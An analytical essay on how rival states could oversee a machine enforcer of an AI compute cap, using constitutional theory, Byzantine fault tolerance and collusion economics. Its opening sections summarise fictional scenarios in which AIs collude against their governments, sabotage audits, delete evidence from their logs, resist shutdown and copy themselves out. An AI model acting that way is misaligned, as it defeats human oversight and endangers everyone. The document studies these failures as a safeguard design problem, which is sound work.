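No single state could build an enforcer that its rivals would trust, so one proposal is for rivals to build it together and watch each other for sabotage. Whether this helps depends on how many of them have to cheat to compromise the machine. In Wheeler's test, a saboteur has to corrupt both compilers. If each has an independent 10% chance of being corrupted, the chance that both are is 1%. But in a jointly trained model, one side can hide a trigger in its own share of the data. If each side independently has a 10% chance of doing so unnoticed, the chance that the model contains at least one trigger is 19%. Building the machine jointly is safer than leaving it to one side when each side can inspect everything the other contributes. Such inspection is realistic for a short program but not for the weights of a large model.

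No states have let a machine enforce a security agreement between them, so the detailed accounts are fictional. In *AI 2027*, the United States and China race to build superhuman AI. In one of its two endings, called "race", the American model Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart have aims of their own that their makers have failed to detect. In 2028 the two secretly agree to support each other against the humans, and each then persuades its own country's military to arm against the other country. In 2029 they propose a peace agreement under which a new AI, Consensus-1, would replace them both and aim to help both countries flourish. The two AIs design Consensus-1 and its hardware together, and international monitors watch as the old chips are replaced. Consensus-1 inherits its designers' aims, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

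The monitors in this story correctly confirm that both countries replaced their chips, but they can't examine the new AI's goals. The outcome depends on assumptions the story has made by 2029, chiefly that both AIs are disloyal, can bargain without their governments knowing, and understand the design of Consensus-1 when no human does. Under these assumptions, no amount of rivalry between the governments would have helped. The ending is therefore a warning against leaving joint construction to AIs, but it is little evidence about how two teams of human engineers who distrust each other would do.

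The "slowdown" ending changes one assumption by making the American model, Safer-4, loyal to its makers, while the Chinese model, DeepCent-2, is not. The Americans warn the Chinese about DeepCent-2 and offer tests that the Chinese can run in their own data centres. The Chinese have older models run the tests, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans suggest that DeepCent-2 sabotaged the tests, since it has effectively run security in those data centres, and the talks stall. DeepCent-2 then makes Safer-4 a secret offer. The two agree on a public peace treaty and a hidden one that divides the resources of outer space, and they design Consensus-1 to enforce both. Its duty to the treaty overrides any later order or attempt to retrain it. Safer-4 reports all this to the White House, but DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the public treaty. The joint project therefore protects only the country whose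 own builder is honest.

An appendix to *AI 2027* explains why states might want such a machine. If a country broke the treaty when Consensus-1 ran on 30% of its chips, it would have to fight that part of its own infrastructure as well as its rival, so neither side would need the other's goodwill. This depends on Consensus-1 being loyal to the treaty, which the appendix says is impossible to achieve today but will be easy once people know how to align a superintelligence. Replacing the chips under supervision would remain "tricky". Joint construction would therefore solve the problem of trust between states only after somebody had found a way to make the machine trustworthy.

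AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a scenario in which rival AIs examine each other before they build anything. It keeps the timeline of *AI 2027* but supposes that several American companies are close to the lead, and that Agent-4 resists when people try to shut it down. After a leaked memo accuses Agent-4 of deceiving its makers, the president orders it and Elara-3, a competitor's model, to test each other. Each gets the other's complete memory and logs. The testing copies have no contact with other copies of their own model, and in a week they run hundreds of tests that would take people months to devise.

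Elara-3 is honest and becomes more and more certain that Agent-4 isn't. But Agent-4 has already removed the worst evidence from its logs, and it points out everything suspicious in Elara-3's record. The human scientists face two expert accusations and can't tell which is right. They judge Agent-4 more likely than not to be misaligned, and the president has it shut down. The Chinese government has a copy of Agent-4 that its spies stole. Its experts lean towards trusting Agent-4 more than Elara-3, partly because their own model steers them that way, but they freeze their copy as a precaution. By then Agent-4 has sent copies of itself to computers around the world.

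The audit did some good, since a probable verdict was enough to justify switching off one model. A treaty would need the opposite decision, that a model is safe enough to enforce the rules, and the audit could not justify that. Its evidence also came largely from the model it was examining. A record that Agent-4 could not alter, such as logs another party had kept from the start, would have made the two accusations easier to tell apart.

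The story still ends with a bargain. Agent-4 and its Chinese ally Deep-2 gain influence over several governments and their weapons, and threaten a war that they would probably lose but that would kill many people. Elara-3 and the White House prefer to settle. The three AIs design a new Consensus-1 to enforce a public treaty on AI and a secret division of outer space, which gives half to Deep-2, a quarter to Agent-4, and a quarter to Elara-3 for the United States and its allies. Chips that can run only Consensus-1 take most of a year to produce. In the meantime, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and hope that less than 5% is hidden. The enforcer works as its designers intended, and the Chinese government, which knew nothing of the secret terms, eventually falls.

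For this to happen, at least one of the designers has to be honest with its government, and all three have to be able to give a new AI exactly the aims they agreed on. In the scenario, they are "fairly certain" of this but not entirely confident. The scenario also assumes that alignment is somewhat easier than in *AI 2027* and that the American government reacts more competently. Its author comments that the AIs are right to trust Consensus-1 because they designed it, whereas many world leaders are wrong to trust it. The leaders think the treaty covers much less than it does, they are too far behind the AIs to extract real guarantees, and they have few alternatives except war. The lack of alternatives would affect human negotiators too. A government that expects a war if the talks fail may accept an enforcer it could not examine, and its rivals will know this.

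Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the main writers of *AI 2027*, thought the sequence of upheaval and grand treaty was a bit too fast and too optimistic, and that the United States might have kept racing or a world war might have broken out. The two works are also not separate arguments for Consensus-1, because the later author borrowed the idea. He had tried one ending without it and another in which it upheld the interests of many nations, and ran into problems with both. He says he doesn't know whether this reflects a lack of imagination or something about the world.

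## Separation of powers and voting among guardians

States that can't build one enforcer they all trust might still accept several guardians, none of which they fully trust, if each can stop the others from abusing their power and nobody has the final say over everything. Writers on constitutions have defended such mutual checks for almost three centuries, and since about 1980 computer scientists have worked out how many dishonest members a voting group can tolerate.

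### Written limits and rival branches

Montesquieu, a French judge and philosopher, wrote in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) that anyone with power tends to abuse it until he meets a limit, so power has to check power. He distinguished the powers to make laws, to carry them out and to judge, and thought people lose their freedom if one person or body holds any two of them. A judge who also makes the laws can decide cases however he likes, and one who also commands the police has the force to oppress people.

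Powers that can block one another may bring government to a standstill. Montesquieu answered that events force them to act, and so to act together. This is less reassuring for an enforcer, because a state with an illegal training run wants the guardians to block one another so that nothing is done about it.

After independence, several American states declared in their constitutions that the legislative, executive and judicial powers must stay separate. In *Federalist 48*, one of the newspaper essays published in 1787 and 1788 in support of the proposed US Constitution, James Madison called such declarations "parchment barriers" and thought they had failed. In Virginia, the governor and judges depended on the legislature for their pay, and Thomas Jefferson, a former governor, reported that the legislature had often decided matters that belonged to the courts.

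Pennsylvania voters had even elected a Council of Censors to review whether the other branches had kept to the constitution. The council found that the legislature had repeatedly violated the constitution. It could censure officials and recommend repealing laws, but it couldn't strike laws down. Madison wrote in *Federalist 50* that some of its leading members had held office during the years under review, and that he had never known its rulings to change what the legislature did.

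Since limits imposed from outside fail, he wanted to arrange the government so that its parts keep one another in place, as he explained in *Federalist 51*. (Most historians credit Madison with the essay, though Founders Online still lists the author as Madison or Hamilton.) Each branch should have a will of its own, so its members should have as little say as possible in appointing those of the others. They should not depend on another branch for their pay, or their independence in everything else would be "merely nominal". Each branch also needs the legal means to resist the others, such as the president's veto, and its members need a personal motive to use them, so "ambition must be made to counteract ambition."

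The compute cap could also be a parchment barrier if it exists only in a treaty. A cap in a chip's firmware is stronger because the chip halts at 10^24 FLOP whether or not its owner accepts the treaty. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for economies in which AI agents trade with one another, relies on this difference. Humans write basic rules that the agents can't change, and the system's architecture enforces them. But such rules don't restrain the people who write them. The compute cap has to fall as training becomes more efficient, and whoever can lower it needs a check that firmware can't provide.

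### Four conditions

Madison's argument implies that mutual checks work under four conditions:

1. The guardians are independent.
2. Their interests are opposed, so each loses something if another abuses its power.
3. Each has the power to block an abuse, as well as to report it.
4. They do not collude.

Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold. Pennsylvania's censors lacked the power to block. Virginia's judges weren't independent, since the legislature paid them. The American and Chinese AIs in *AI 2027* had opposed interests and still struck a secret bargain. Madison said little about collusion between branches, and national parties formed within a decade of his essay. A president and a congressional majority from the same party often gain more by helping each other than by defending the powers of their offices.

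The simplest way to separate the four powers behind the compute cap would be to give each to a different body. Sensors on the chips would detect large training runs. A panel of AI judges would decide whether a run broke the cap. A shutdown controller would carry out penalties, and a council of states would set the cap. Montesquieu's warning applies to letting the council judge as well, since it could wait for a rival's training run to finish, lower the cap, and convict the rival. The treaty could prevent this by applying a new cap only to runs that start later and by letting the judges refuse to apply a cap that singles out one state.

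Dividing power among several bodies can make a wrongful shutdown more likely unless each body can block it. Suppose that the sensors, the judges and the controller each have an independent 10% chance of capture. If the judges see only the sensor readings, and the controller can act alone, then capturing any one of the three is enough to cause a wrongful shutdown. Captured sensors can send false readings to honest judges, captured judges can send a false verdict to an honest controller, and a captured controller can carry out the shutdown on its own. The chance that at least one is captured is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, compared with 10% if a single body did everything.

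Now suppose that a shutdown physically requires three keys, and that each body checks its own evidence before using its key. The judges might have readings from electricity meters as well as chip sensors, and the controller might check the operator's own records. This separation makes a wrongful shutdown less likely, because all three bodies would have to be captured, which has a 0.1% chance. But it also lets more breaches go unpunished, because any one captured body can block a deserved shutdown, and there is a 27% chance that at least one is captured.

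Opposed interests are the hardest condition to transfer to machines. Madison expected a senator to defend the Senate because his own importance depends on it. A shutdown controller has no such motive, but it may not need one if its firmware rejects every order that lacks the right signatures. This works as long as nobody can secretly replace the firmware. A machine that learns might acquire something like ambition, but few builders would deliberately train an AI to value its own power so that it resists other AIs. Relying on the ambition of governments is probably safer. The United States and China could each supply a judge and publicly defend its votes, and each would have a reason to expose the other's judge if it cheated.

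### How many judges must agree

If a panel of judges votes, its quorum determines which errors it is prone to. Suppose there are five judges, each with an independent 10% chance of being corrupt, and that the corrupt ones always vote together for the wrong result. If three votes are enough for a penalty, a wrongful penalty needs at least three corrupt judges, and the chance of that is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856,

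or about 0.86%. Three corrupt judges can also block a deserved penalty, since only two honest ones remain, so this happens just as often. If the verdict has to be unanimous, a wrongful penalty needs five corrupt judges, which has a chance of 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. But a single corrupt judge can then block a deserved penalty, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can with its veto, and the chance of having at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

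| Votes needed, out of five | Wrongful penalty | Deserved penalty blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.046% |
| 3 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 | 0.046% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

The best quorum depends on how much worse one error is than the other. If judges face guilty and innocent operators equally often, requiring four votes instead of three is worthwhile only if imposing a wrongful penalty is more than nine times as bad as blocking a justified one. Requiring five instead of four is worthwhile only if it is more than 729 times as bad. Requiring two instead of three is better if blocking a justified penalty is more than nine times as bad as imposing a wrongful one.

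A treaty can set different quorums for different penalties. Two judges could be enough to halt a run for a day, because an operator can recover from a wrongful halt. Blowing the fuses in the operator's chips is permanent, so it might need four judges.

The effect of a 0.86% chance of a corrupt panel also depends on how long judges serve. If the same five sit for ten years, there is a 0.86% chance that the panel is corrupt throughout, and every verdict might then be wrong. If officials draw five judges at random from a large pool for each case, about nine verdicts in 1,000 will come from corrupt panels. The expected number of bad verdicts is the same, but with fresh panels a state that loses a case can ask for another hearing and will probably get an honest panel. However, frequent redrawing needs a large pool of really different judges, and few organisations can build advanced AI models.

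All of these figures assume that the judges fail independently. If the five judges are copies of one model, either all are corrupt or none is, and the chances of a wrongful penalty and of a blocked one both return to 10%, whatever the quorum. Even a little dependence greatly raises the risk of a wrongful penalty. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an attacker corrupts all five judges through a shared supplier, and that otherwise they fail independently as before. With a quorum of three, the chance of a wrongful penalty rises from 0.86% to about 1.85%. With unanimity it rises from 0.001% to about 1%, a thousandfold increase. A government that relies on a high quorum to prevent wrongful penalties therefore has more reason to worry about shared suppliers than one that accepts a simple majority.

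Judges with opposed interests can cancel out each other's votes. Suppose two rival states each appoint one of the five judges, and in a case against one of them, its judge always votes to acquit and the rival's judge always votes to convict. The other three judges then decide the case, and a penalty needs two of their votes. The chance that at least two of the three are corrupt is 2.8%, so both kinds of error are about three times as likely as with five impartial judges. That may be acceptable if it gives both rivals a panel they can agree on. But if the verdict had to be unanimous, the accused state's judge would block every penalty, and the cap could not be enforced against any state with a judge on the panel.

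### Who may switch the enforcer off

An enforcer may malfunction or fall under one state's control, so the states need a stop vote, a rule that says which of them together may switch it off. Let n be the number of states, c the largest number that might cheat together, and t the number of votes needed to stop the machine. Two things can go wrong. The cheats may switch off a working enforcer to escape it, which they can't do if t is more than c. They may also keep a captured enforcer running by refusing to vote against it. To overrule them, the n − c honest states need enough votes by themselves, so t can be at most n − c. Together these give

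c + 1 ≤ t ≤ n − c.

No value of t satisfies this unless n is at least 2c + 1, so the honest states must outnumber the cheats.

With nine states and two cheats, any threshold from three to seven works. With four cheats, only a threshold of five works, and with five cheats, no threshold works.

When two states vote on whether to shut off the enforcer and one of them might cheat, no voting threshold works. If one vote is enough, the cheating state can switch the enforcer off the day before starting a forbidden run. If both votes are required, a cheating state that has captured the enforcer can refuse to stop it. The United States and China can't solve this by drafting the voting rule more carefully, because the threshold can only be one vote or two.

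With a third state voting, a rule that requires two votes is safe if at most one of the three cheats. But the third state decides whenever the two main powers disagree, so both have a reason to bribe or threaten it. If either succeeds, two of the three states are cheating and the rule fails. Several states from different regions would probably be harder to control, but each would have to be able to examine the enforcer and reach its own view.

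The formula also assumes that states act separately, but allies often act together. Suppose a nine-member council has five members from one alliance and four that belong to no alliance. If the five would cheat together, c is five, so the council needs at least eleven members, and the two new ones must be outside the alliance. This is essentially Madison's warning in *Federalist 51* about a society in which the stronger faction can easily unite and oppress the weaker.

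A further assumption is that all honest states recognise a fault. They may disagree about whether the enforcer malfunctioned or correctly caught a cheat. If there are nine states, two of them cheats, and stopping the machine takes seven votes, a single doubtful honest state prevents a necessary stop. With a threshold of five, the vote still passes if two honest states doubt. The threshold should therefore usually be well below the maximum, but if it is near the minimum, the cheats need to persuade only one or two honest states to stop a machine that works.

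### When a cheat tells different stories

So far we have assumed that everyone sees the same votes. But the enforcer might run on computers in several countries, with no central office that all the countries trust to count the votes. Each computer then has to learn the votes from the others, and a cheating state can tell one computer that it voted to stop and another that it voted to continue.

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, studied this problem in computers with faulty parts. They imagined generals camped around an enemy city who communicate only by messenger. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, but some of the generals, perhaps including him, are traitors. The loyal lieutenants must all obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey the order he sent.

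Three generals can't guarantee that the loyal ones will agree if one is a traitor. In treaty terms, suppose Washington tells Beijing that it votes to stop the enforcer, and Delhi tells Beijing that it heard Washington vote to continue. Either Delhi is lying, or Washington voted both ways and Delhi is reporting truthfully. Beijing receives the same messages in both cases, and it has to believe Washington, because Washington may be honest. By the same reasoning, Delhi has to believe what Washington told it. So if Washington is the cheat, Beijing turns off its part of the enforcer and Delhi keeps its part running.

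A fourth state solves the problem. Washington sends its vote to the other three, who tell one another what they heard and go with the majority. If Washington is honest and one of the others lies, the two honest recipients each have two true reports and one false one. If Washington is the one lying, the other three are honest and compare the same three reports, so they reach the same result.

In general, coping with f cheats takes at least 3f + 1 states. If some method let 3f states cope with f cheats, three generals could use it to cope with one traitor by each playing the part of f states, since the traitor would control only f of them. But three generals can't cope with a traitor, so no such method exists. Nine states can therefore tolerate only two cheats, whereas the stop vote tolerates four if the votes are counted honestly.

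The stricter bound applies when a state can misreport what another told it, so it disappears if states sign their messages with unforgeable signatures. If Washington signs one vote to stop and another to continue, Beijing and Delhi can show each other the signed votes. They then know that Washington cheated and can follow a rule agreed in advance for such cases. With signatures, the honest states can agree on who voted for what, however many states cheat. They still need to outnumber the cheats to avoid being outvoted.

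Governments already use digital signatures, but they still need the stricter bound if a state can delay traffic on the network. The result for signed messages in "The Byzantine Generals Problem" assumes that every message arrives and that everyone notices if one is missing. When messages can be delayed, the other states can't tell whether a silent state is cheating or its message is late, so to avoid waiting forever they have to act once they have heard from n − f states. Two groups of that size might act on opposite results unless they always share an honest member, who would refuse to support both. They share at least n − 2f members, and this has to be more than f to guarantee an honest one, so n must be at least 3f + 1. For example, nine states with three possible cheats would act in groups of six, and two such groups might have only the three cheats in common.

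Lamport and colleagues note that the Byzantine generals problem is trivial for two generals, because there is no third to receive a conflicting message. The United States and China face a different problem. Each might misuse its vote, and better communication doesn't help with that.

Agreement about a message also does not make it true. The 1982 paper, partly funded by the US army's missile defence command, points out that a faulty input can give every computer the same meaningless value. It recommends several radars as well as several computing sites for a missile defence system. The enforcer likewise needs several sensors, because otherwise one broken meter could lead five honest judges to convict an operator unanimously.

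### What it costs to prevent collusion

The voting formulas allow for cheats who act together but assume that only a limited number of guardians cheat. Collusion can increase that number, because honest guardians may find it profitable to join the cheats. The standard account of this in economics is Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a 1985 working paper published as a journal article in 1986.

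Tirole's model has an owner, a worker and a supervisor. The worker knows how productive he naturally is, but the owner sees only what he produces. A productive worker can gain by passing for an unproductive one, since the owner will then expect less of him. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of the worker's ability. He can't forge proof, but he can hide it and claim to have found nothing. A productive worker will therefore offer to share his gain with a supervisor who hides the proof. To prevent this, the owner has to pay the supervisor at least as much for producing proof as the worker would pay him to hide it. Supervision then costs more, so the owner uses it less than he would with an honest supervisor. Tirole concludes that such coalitions can greatly reduce supervision and communication within an organisation.

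Suppose an inspector has proof that a company trained a model above the cap, and that hiding it is worth $1 billion to the company. A secret payment is awkward to make and spend, so assume that each dollar is worth 50 cents to the inspector. A bribe could then be worth up to $500 million to him, so the treaty has to pay him at least that much for the proof. With two breaches a year, these rewards would cost at least $1 billion a year.

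Heavier penalties increase the reward needed to keep the inspector honest. If the company also faces a fine of $1 billion, hiding the proof is worth $2 billion to it, and the reward has to double. A harsh penalty still deters some breaches, but a company that breaks the cap anyway will pay more to corrupt the inspector.

More inspectors reduce the cost if each has the proof and can publish it without the others' consent. If there are five and only the first to report gets the reward, the company has to bribe all five, because any of them could collect it. A reward of $100 million is then enough, because the company would have to spend $200 million on each inspector, or $1 billion in total. This is a reason to let any one guardian publish evidence, even if punishment needs several votes. Rewards must still depend on proof that nobody can forge, or inspectors will invent breaches to collect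 them.

Xiong, in an unreviewed student paper based on Tirole's model, similarly finds that adding supervisors side by side always helps the owner, but extending a chain beyond a supervisor of the supervisor is never worthwhile.

An inspector can also take money in advance not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility and a cost of supervision to Tirole's model. It shows that the owner can ignore such bribes if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. A machine enforcer would probably meet this condition for declared data centres, since it can check each one every day at little cost and its records would reveal a missed check. The condition is less likely to hold for hidden data centres, because an inspector can fail to search the right building.

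These rewards work on people and companies, whose interest in money is easy to estimate. Nobody knows what would persuade an AI judge that has acquired aims of its own to stay silent, so nobody can calculate how large its reward for honest reporting should be. It might want another AI's promise to approve something later rather than money. Designers may instead try to prevent AI guardians from communicating, but METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI models, found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had discovered a way to exchange messages.

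Designers could also make a bargain hard to carry out by hiding which country each case comes from. An AI judge that had agreed to protect one country then couldn't identify that country's cases. The operators' names are easy to remove, but electricity records and chip types might still reveal the country.

### Whether a loop ends the regress

A loop of mutual checks removes the need for a last guardian, because every guardian in the loop has an overseer. But the loop protects states only while the four conditions hold, so someone has to check that the five judges don't share a supplier, that no state pays another state's inspectors, that the keys still work, and that the judges aren't in secret contact. Whoever does this is also a guardian. If an official certifies five copies of one model as independent, the chance of a wrongful verdict rises from 0.86% to 10%, even if the official never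 interferes in a case.

The regress doesn't necessarily start again, because members of the loop can do this work for one another. Each state could choose its own judge and inspect the others' judges, and a majority could expel any judge that failed inspection. Like the stop vote, this works only if honest states outnumber cheating ones. A loop can therefore repair itself after a few failures, but not once most members are colluding, since those who would have to report the collusion are part of it.

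Madison called dependence on the people the "primary control on the government" and the rival branches "auxiliary precautions", so his scheme didn't rely only on the branches checking each other. He also allowed an exception to the rule that branches shouldn't appoint each other's members. Judges need rare expertise, so another branch may choose them, and lifetime tenure will soon free them from any sense of dependence on the branch that chose them. Builders of AI judges are also scarce, so one state may have to supply judges for others. Tenure is riskier for AI judges, because nobody can correct a judge that can't be replaced.

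Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, proposes a much larger version of this scheme for AI agents that do business with one another. One branch sets the rules of a task, another carries it out, and a third checks the result before release. More than sixty AI-run institutions oversee the agents and one another. Ruan, who works for the foundation developing the system, asks where that oversight ends and answers that the question has "a constitutional answer in design but not a formal proof".

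The design is unclear about which guardian would come last. Ruan names a board of human trustees as the end of the chain, but a few lines later gives that position to the Constitutional Alignment Engine, software that checks whether rules are consistent with the system's charter. He wants to define when the engine may override the board, and the board would have to approve amendments to the charter. If both provisions applied, the chain would end with the board and the engine checking each other. That arrangement would be weak for the same reason that no stop vote works between two states.

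Ruan also wants outsiders to hold the board to account through public disclosure, challenges by civil society groups and reviews by regulators. He leaves it to later research to determine whether that would be enough. He would like a proof that supervision among the AI institutions contains no loops. Such a proof would guarantee that the chain ends somewhere, but not that whoever is at the end is honest.

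The paper leaves two other problems open. The first is the order in which to set up the institutions, since some have to exist before others can safely start. Ruan suggests beginning with eight, including a court, a register of agents and the engine. The second is regulatory capture. Ruan claims in the summary that the proposed structure prevents it, but concedes in the research agenda that the institutions "remain susceptible" to it and that there is no formal way to detect it. The working paper has not been peer reviewed and its main case study is a design exercise, so there is little evidence yet that the scheme works even for commerce, where companies can at least appeal to ordinary courts.

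No court can compel the strongest states, and states do not all answer to a single people, so they would have to keep the four conditions true themselves. Madison suggests in *Federalist 51* why even the strong might do so. Where no government protects the weak, the strong are uncertain of their own position too, so they gradually come to want a government that protects everyone. A country that leads in AI this year might accept inspection of its own judges because it may not lead in ten years. The argument is much weaker for a country that expects its lead to become permanent, and some people in the AI industry expect whoever builds the most advanced systems first to gain a permanent lead.

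## Incentives and the power to stop the enforcer

The Scottish philosopher David Hume would have doubted that a country expecting a permanent lead could ignore everyone else. In "Of the First Principles of Government" (1741), he asked why the many let the few govern them so easily. Force is always on the side of the governed, he wrote, so "the governors have nothing to support them but opinion". He thought this was true even of despots. A sultan of Egypt could drive his subjects like animals, but he had to lead his soldiers, the Mamelukes, by their opinions.

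Hume thought that even rule by fear depends on opinion. A tyrant can overpower only a few people by his own strength, so his subjects fear him only because each expects others to carry out his orders. On this view, the regress of guardians needs no last guardian. The ruler depends on his soldiers, and each soldier obeys because he expects the others to obey.

In *A model of equilibrium institutions*, Guimaraes and Sheedy (2010) build a regress of this kind and resolve it. People in power set the rules to suit themselves, limited by the threat of rebellion. Rebels who win take power and face the next rebels, so what today's rulers can take depends on what the next rulers could take, and so on. As a simplified illustration, suppose subjects tolerate a tax of 10 coins plus half of whatever they expect the next ruler to take. If they expect 30, the present ruler can take 25. But the next ruler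 will be in the same position, so 30 was the wrong forecast. The forecast is correct only at 20, because 10 plus half of 20 is 20. The tax stays at this value, called a fixed point, without an outside authority enforcing it.

### Hurwicz's finite chains

Hurwicz devoted his Nobel lecture to Juvenal's question, which he analyzes as a game. The rules of a game allow certain strategies, which he calls legal, but people can also choose illegal ones, such as bribery. His "true game" includes both kinds and their consequences. Enforcement succeeds if illegal strategies are less attractive than legal ones. Hurwicz doesn't require legal strategies to be better whatever others do, since a law-abiding person may lose out when everyone else cheats.

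Leonid Hurwicz rejects the common claim that a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone, enforces itself. The claim holds only if players consider only legal strategies. For example, a treaty might give states no reason to misreport their computing to an inspector but still leave them with good reason to bribe the inspector. The true game, which includes illegal strategies, is harder to write down when the enforcer is a machine, because it also includes things the machine could do that its designers never thought of.

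Some enforcement needs no guardian. Hurwicz mentions car parks where spikes slash the tyres of drivers who leave by the wrong exit, and tribes in Washington state that used to leave offenders on an island without a boat. A chip that halts at 10^24 FLOP works like the tyre spikes, except that someone can rewrite its firmware.

Where enforcement does need guardians, some of them may be what Hurwicz calls "intervenors", people who believe in the rules and have enough power, money or respect to discourage misconduct by those below them. He thinks such people exist but are rare, and that Plato's Glaucon assumed every guardian was one.

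He also argues that a finite chain can work without them. In one example, police officers and their supervisors are corrupt, but the supervisors hold elected office. Voters harmed by the corruption can vote the supervisors out, so the supervisors discipline the officers to protect themselves. In another example, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share up the chain of supervisors. Judicial officials ended this with a sting, which resembles the planted orders in Rahman's scheme. These officials were not elected, but the arrests helped their careers and protected them from blame.

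Hurwicz's voters have an incentive to act and the power to do so. His examples also assume that the person at the end of the chain can see the abuse. Under the compute cap, a government whose data centres the machine wrongly closed would see the abuse and have an incentive to stop it, but might not have the power.

His last arrangement is a circle of three guards, in which each watches another and one of them also watches a treasure. He says it works if being watched is enough to make a guard honest. The arrangement depends almost entirely on that assumption, because the circle doesn't explain what makes a guard act on what he sees. The case of the voters has a similar gap, since each of them may stay at home because he expects the others to stay at home.

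### A ruler and two groups

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens, who can restrain a ruler only by acting together and who don't all have the same reason to act.

His game has a ruler and two groups, A and B. The ruler decides whether to rob one group, both or neither. Each group then resists or gives in. If both resist, the ruler falls, but neither group can topple him alone. The following numbers are illustrative. Each group has 8 a year, and the ruler gets 2 a year from holding office. He can take 3 from either group. Resisting costs a group 1, whether or not it succeeds. If the ruler falls, he gets nothing and the groups recover what he took. Suppose he robs only B:

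| | B resists | B gives in |
|---|---|---|
| A resists | Ruler 0, A 7, B 7 | Ruler 5, A 7, B 5 |
| A gives in | Ruler 5, A 8, B 4 | Ruler 5, A 8, B 5 |

A gets 8 if it gives in and 7 if it resists, whatever B does. B expects A to give in, so B gives in too, and the ruler gets 5 instead of 2. Robbing both groups is riskier for him, because each would then resist if it expected the other to. If neither expects the other to resist, both give in and he takes 6.

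If the same players meet every year, other outcomes become stable. Suppose that both groups resist any theft from either of them. If one fails to help, neither trusts the other again, and the ruler robs both from then on. If A abandons B, it saves 1 this year and loses 3 in every later year. A should therefore help as long as it values a gain next year at more than a quarter of the same gain this year. The ruler foresees this and robs nobody.

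Stopping the enforcer is harder when it can offer bribes, but not hopeless. Bandeira (2024) studies constitutions whose enforcement depends on people whom a leader can bribe or threaten. In the example, the ruler could give A part of what he takes from B. Even if he gave A the full 3 he takes, A should still resist if it values next year more than four sevenths (about 57%) as much as this year.

But worse outcomes are just as stable. If A is confident that the ruler will only ever rob B, A gains nothing by resisting, and B can't stop the ruler alone. The ruler only needs to convince one group that it will never be a target. Weingast's *The Political Impediments to Economic Reform* makes a similar point about dictatorships. Even a repressive regime needs supporters, but it often survives because its many opponents are divided.

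### Why a red line helps

B gets 4 if it resists alone, 7 if A joins, and 5 if it gives in. So B should resist only if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that A will join. A has to guess what B will guess. This puts a number on Hume's "opinion", since the same two groups can be free or exploited depending on whether they think the chance that the other will resist is above or below one in three.

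A public rule can settle those guesses. *Conventions Morals and Strategy* (2021) describes conventions as creating consistent expectations around a focal point, an outcome people choose because each expects the others to choose it, and adds that law itself may be nothing more. Under the rule "no taxes without a vote of parliament", A knows that a tax on B without a vote is a breach, and B knows that A knows it. The rule "the ruler shall govern fairly" doesn't give them this shared knowledge, because A may decide that B deserved the ruler's treatment. *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* accordingly puts publicly clear limits on rulers first among the conditions for a self-enforcing constitution. States can likewise use a compute cap of 10^24 FLOP as a red line, but not a ban on "dangerous training".

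Weingast applies his game to England's Glorious Revolution. The Stuart kings had acted against the Whigs while most Tories stood by, until James II turned on the Tories too. In 1688 the two parties combined to replace him, and the Declaration of Rights of 1689 listed things a monarch may not do.

In Ivory Coast, by contrast, President Bédié promoted a doctrine of national identity that divided Ivorians of local descent from those of immigrant descent, according to du Plessis, Jansen and Siebrits (2014) in *Democratisation in Africa*. The two groups never united against his breaches of the constitution, and it took a military coup to remove him. Du Plessis and colleagues stress that joint resistance doesn't arise by itself. Groups must agree on a pact that limits the government and leaves each of them better off, and each must be willing to change its behaviour and defend the pact if the others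 do. Such a pact can also hold on most issues but fail on one. Mittal and Weingast (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, think the United States constitution was self-enforcing by about 1800, except over slavery.

All this assumes that everybody can see what the ruler does. *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon 2006) drops that assumption. In its model, a ruler divides a fixed sum among many citizens and falls if enough of them protest despite the personal burden. If each citizen sees only his own share and small protests go unnoticed, the citizens get nothing in every equilibrium. Regular elections solve this problem because everyone knows the date, so a ruler who cancels the vote or blatantly rigs it gives all citizens the same signal at the same moment. The election result also pools what citizens privately know about how he has governed.

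States under a machine enforcer are in a similar position to the citizens in Fearon's account, because each state knows which of its own data centres the machine closed but can't easily judge closures elsewhere. A scheduled vote on renewing the machine's authority would serve the same purpose for them as elections do for those citizens.

Fearon shows that without such a vote, when evidence is unclear, citizens must sometimes rebel against a ruler who did nothing wrong, or the threat of rebellion stops working. The machine in the earlier example wrongly closes 3.65 data centres a year on average. If states agreed to switch it off after eight confirmed mistakes in one year, they would switch off a machine that nobody had captured about once in 30 years, by chance alone. Under the same rule, someone who had captured the machine could pass off a few deliberate closures a year as mistakes.

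### Two states and a machine

In this version of the game, a machine enforcer replaces the ruler and two rival states replace the groups. Each state gets 8 a year from the agreement. If the machine wrongly closes data centres in state B, B loses 3. The states can stop the machine only if both act, for instance by each cutting power to the part on its own soil, and each loses 1 in enforcement by doing so. The stop vote determines which states may switch the machine off, while this game models whether they can and will.

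Rivalry makes cooperation harder than in Weingast's game. When B's laboratories close, A moves ahead, which might be worth 1 to A. A then gets 7 this year if it helps B and 9 if it doesn't. If cooperation breaks down and the machine mistreats both states from then on, each loses 3 and gains 1 from the other's loss, so each gets 6 a year instead of 8. By helping, A gives up 2 this year to avoid losing 2 in every later year. This is worthwhile only if A values a payoff next year at more than half of the same payoff this year, compared with a quarter in Weingast's game.

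Most governments would pass that test, but one that hopes to win the race may not. Suppose it values next year at 90% of this year, but thinks it has an even chance each year of gaining a lead that would put it beyond the machine's reach. It would then value next year's cooperation at only 45% of this year's, so it should let B suffer.

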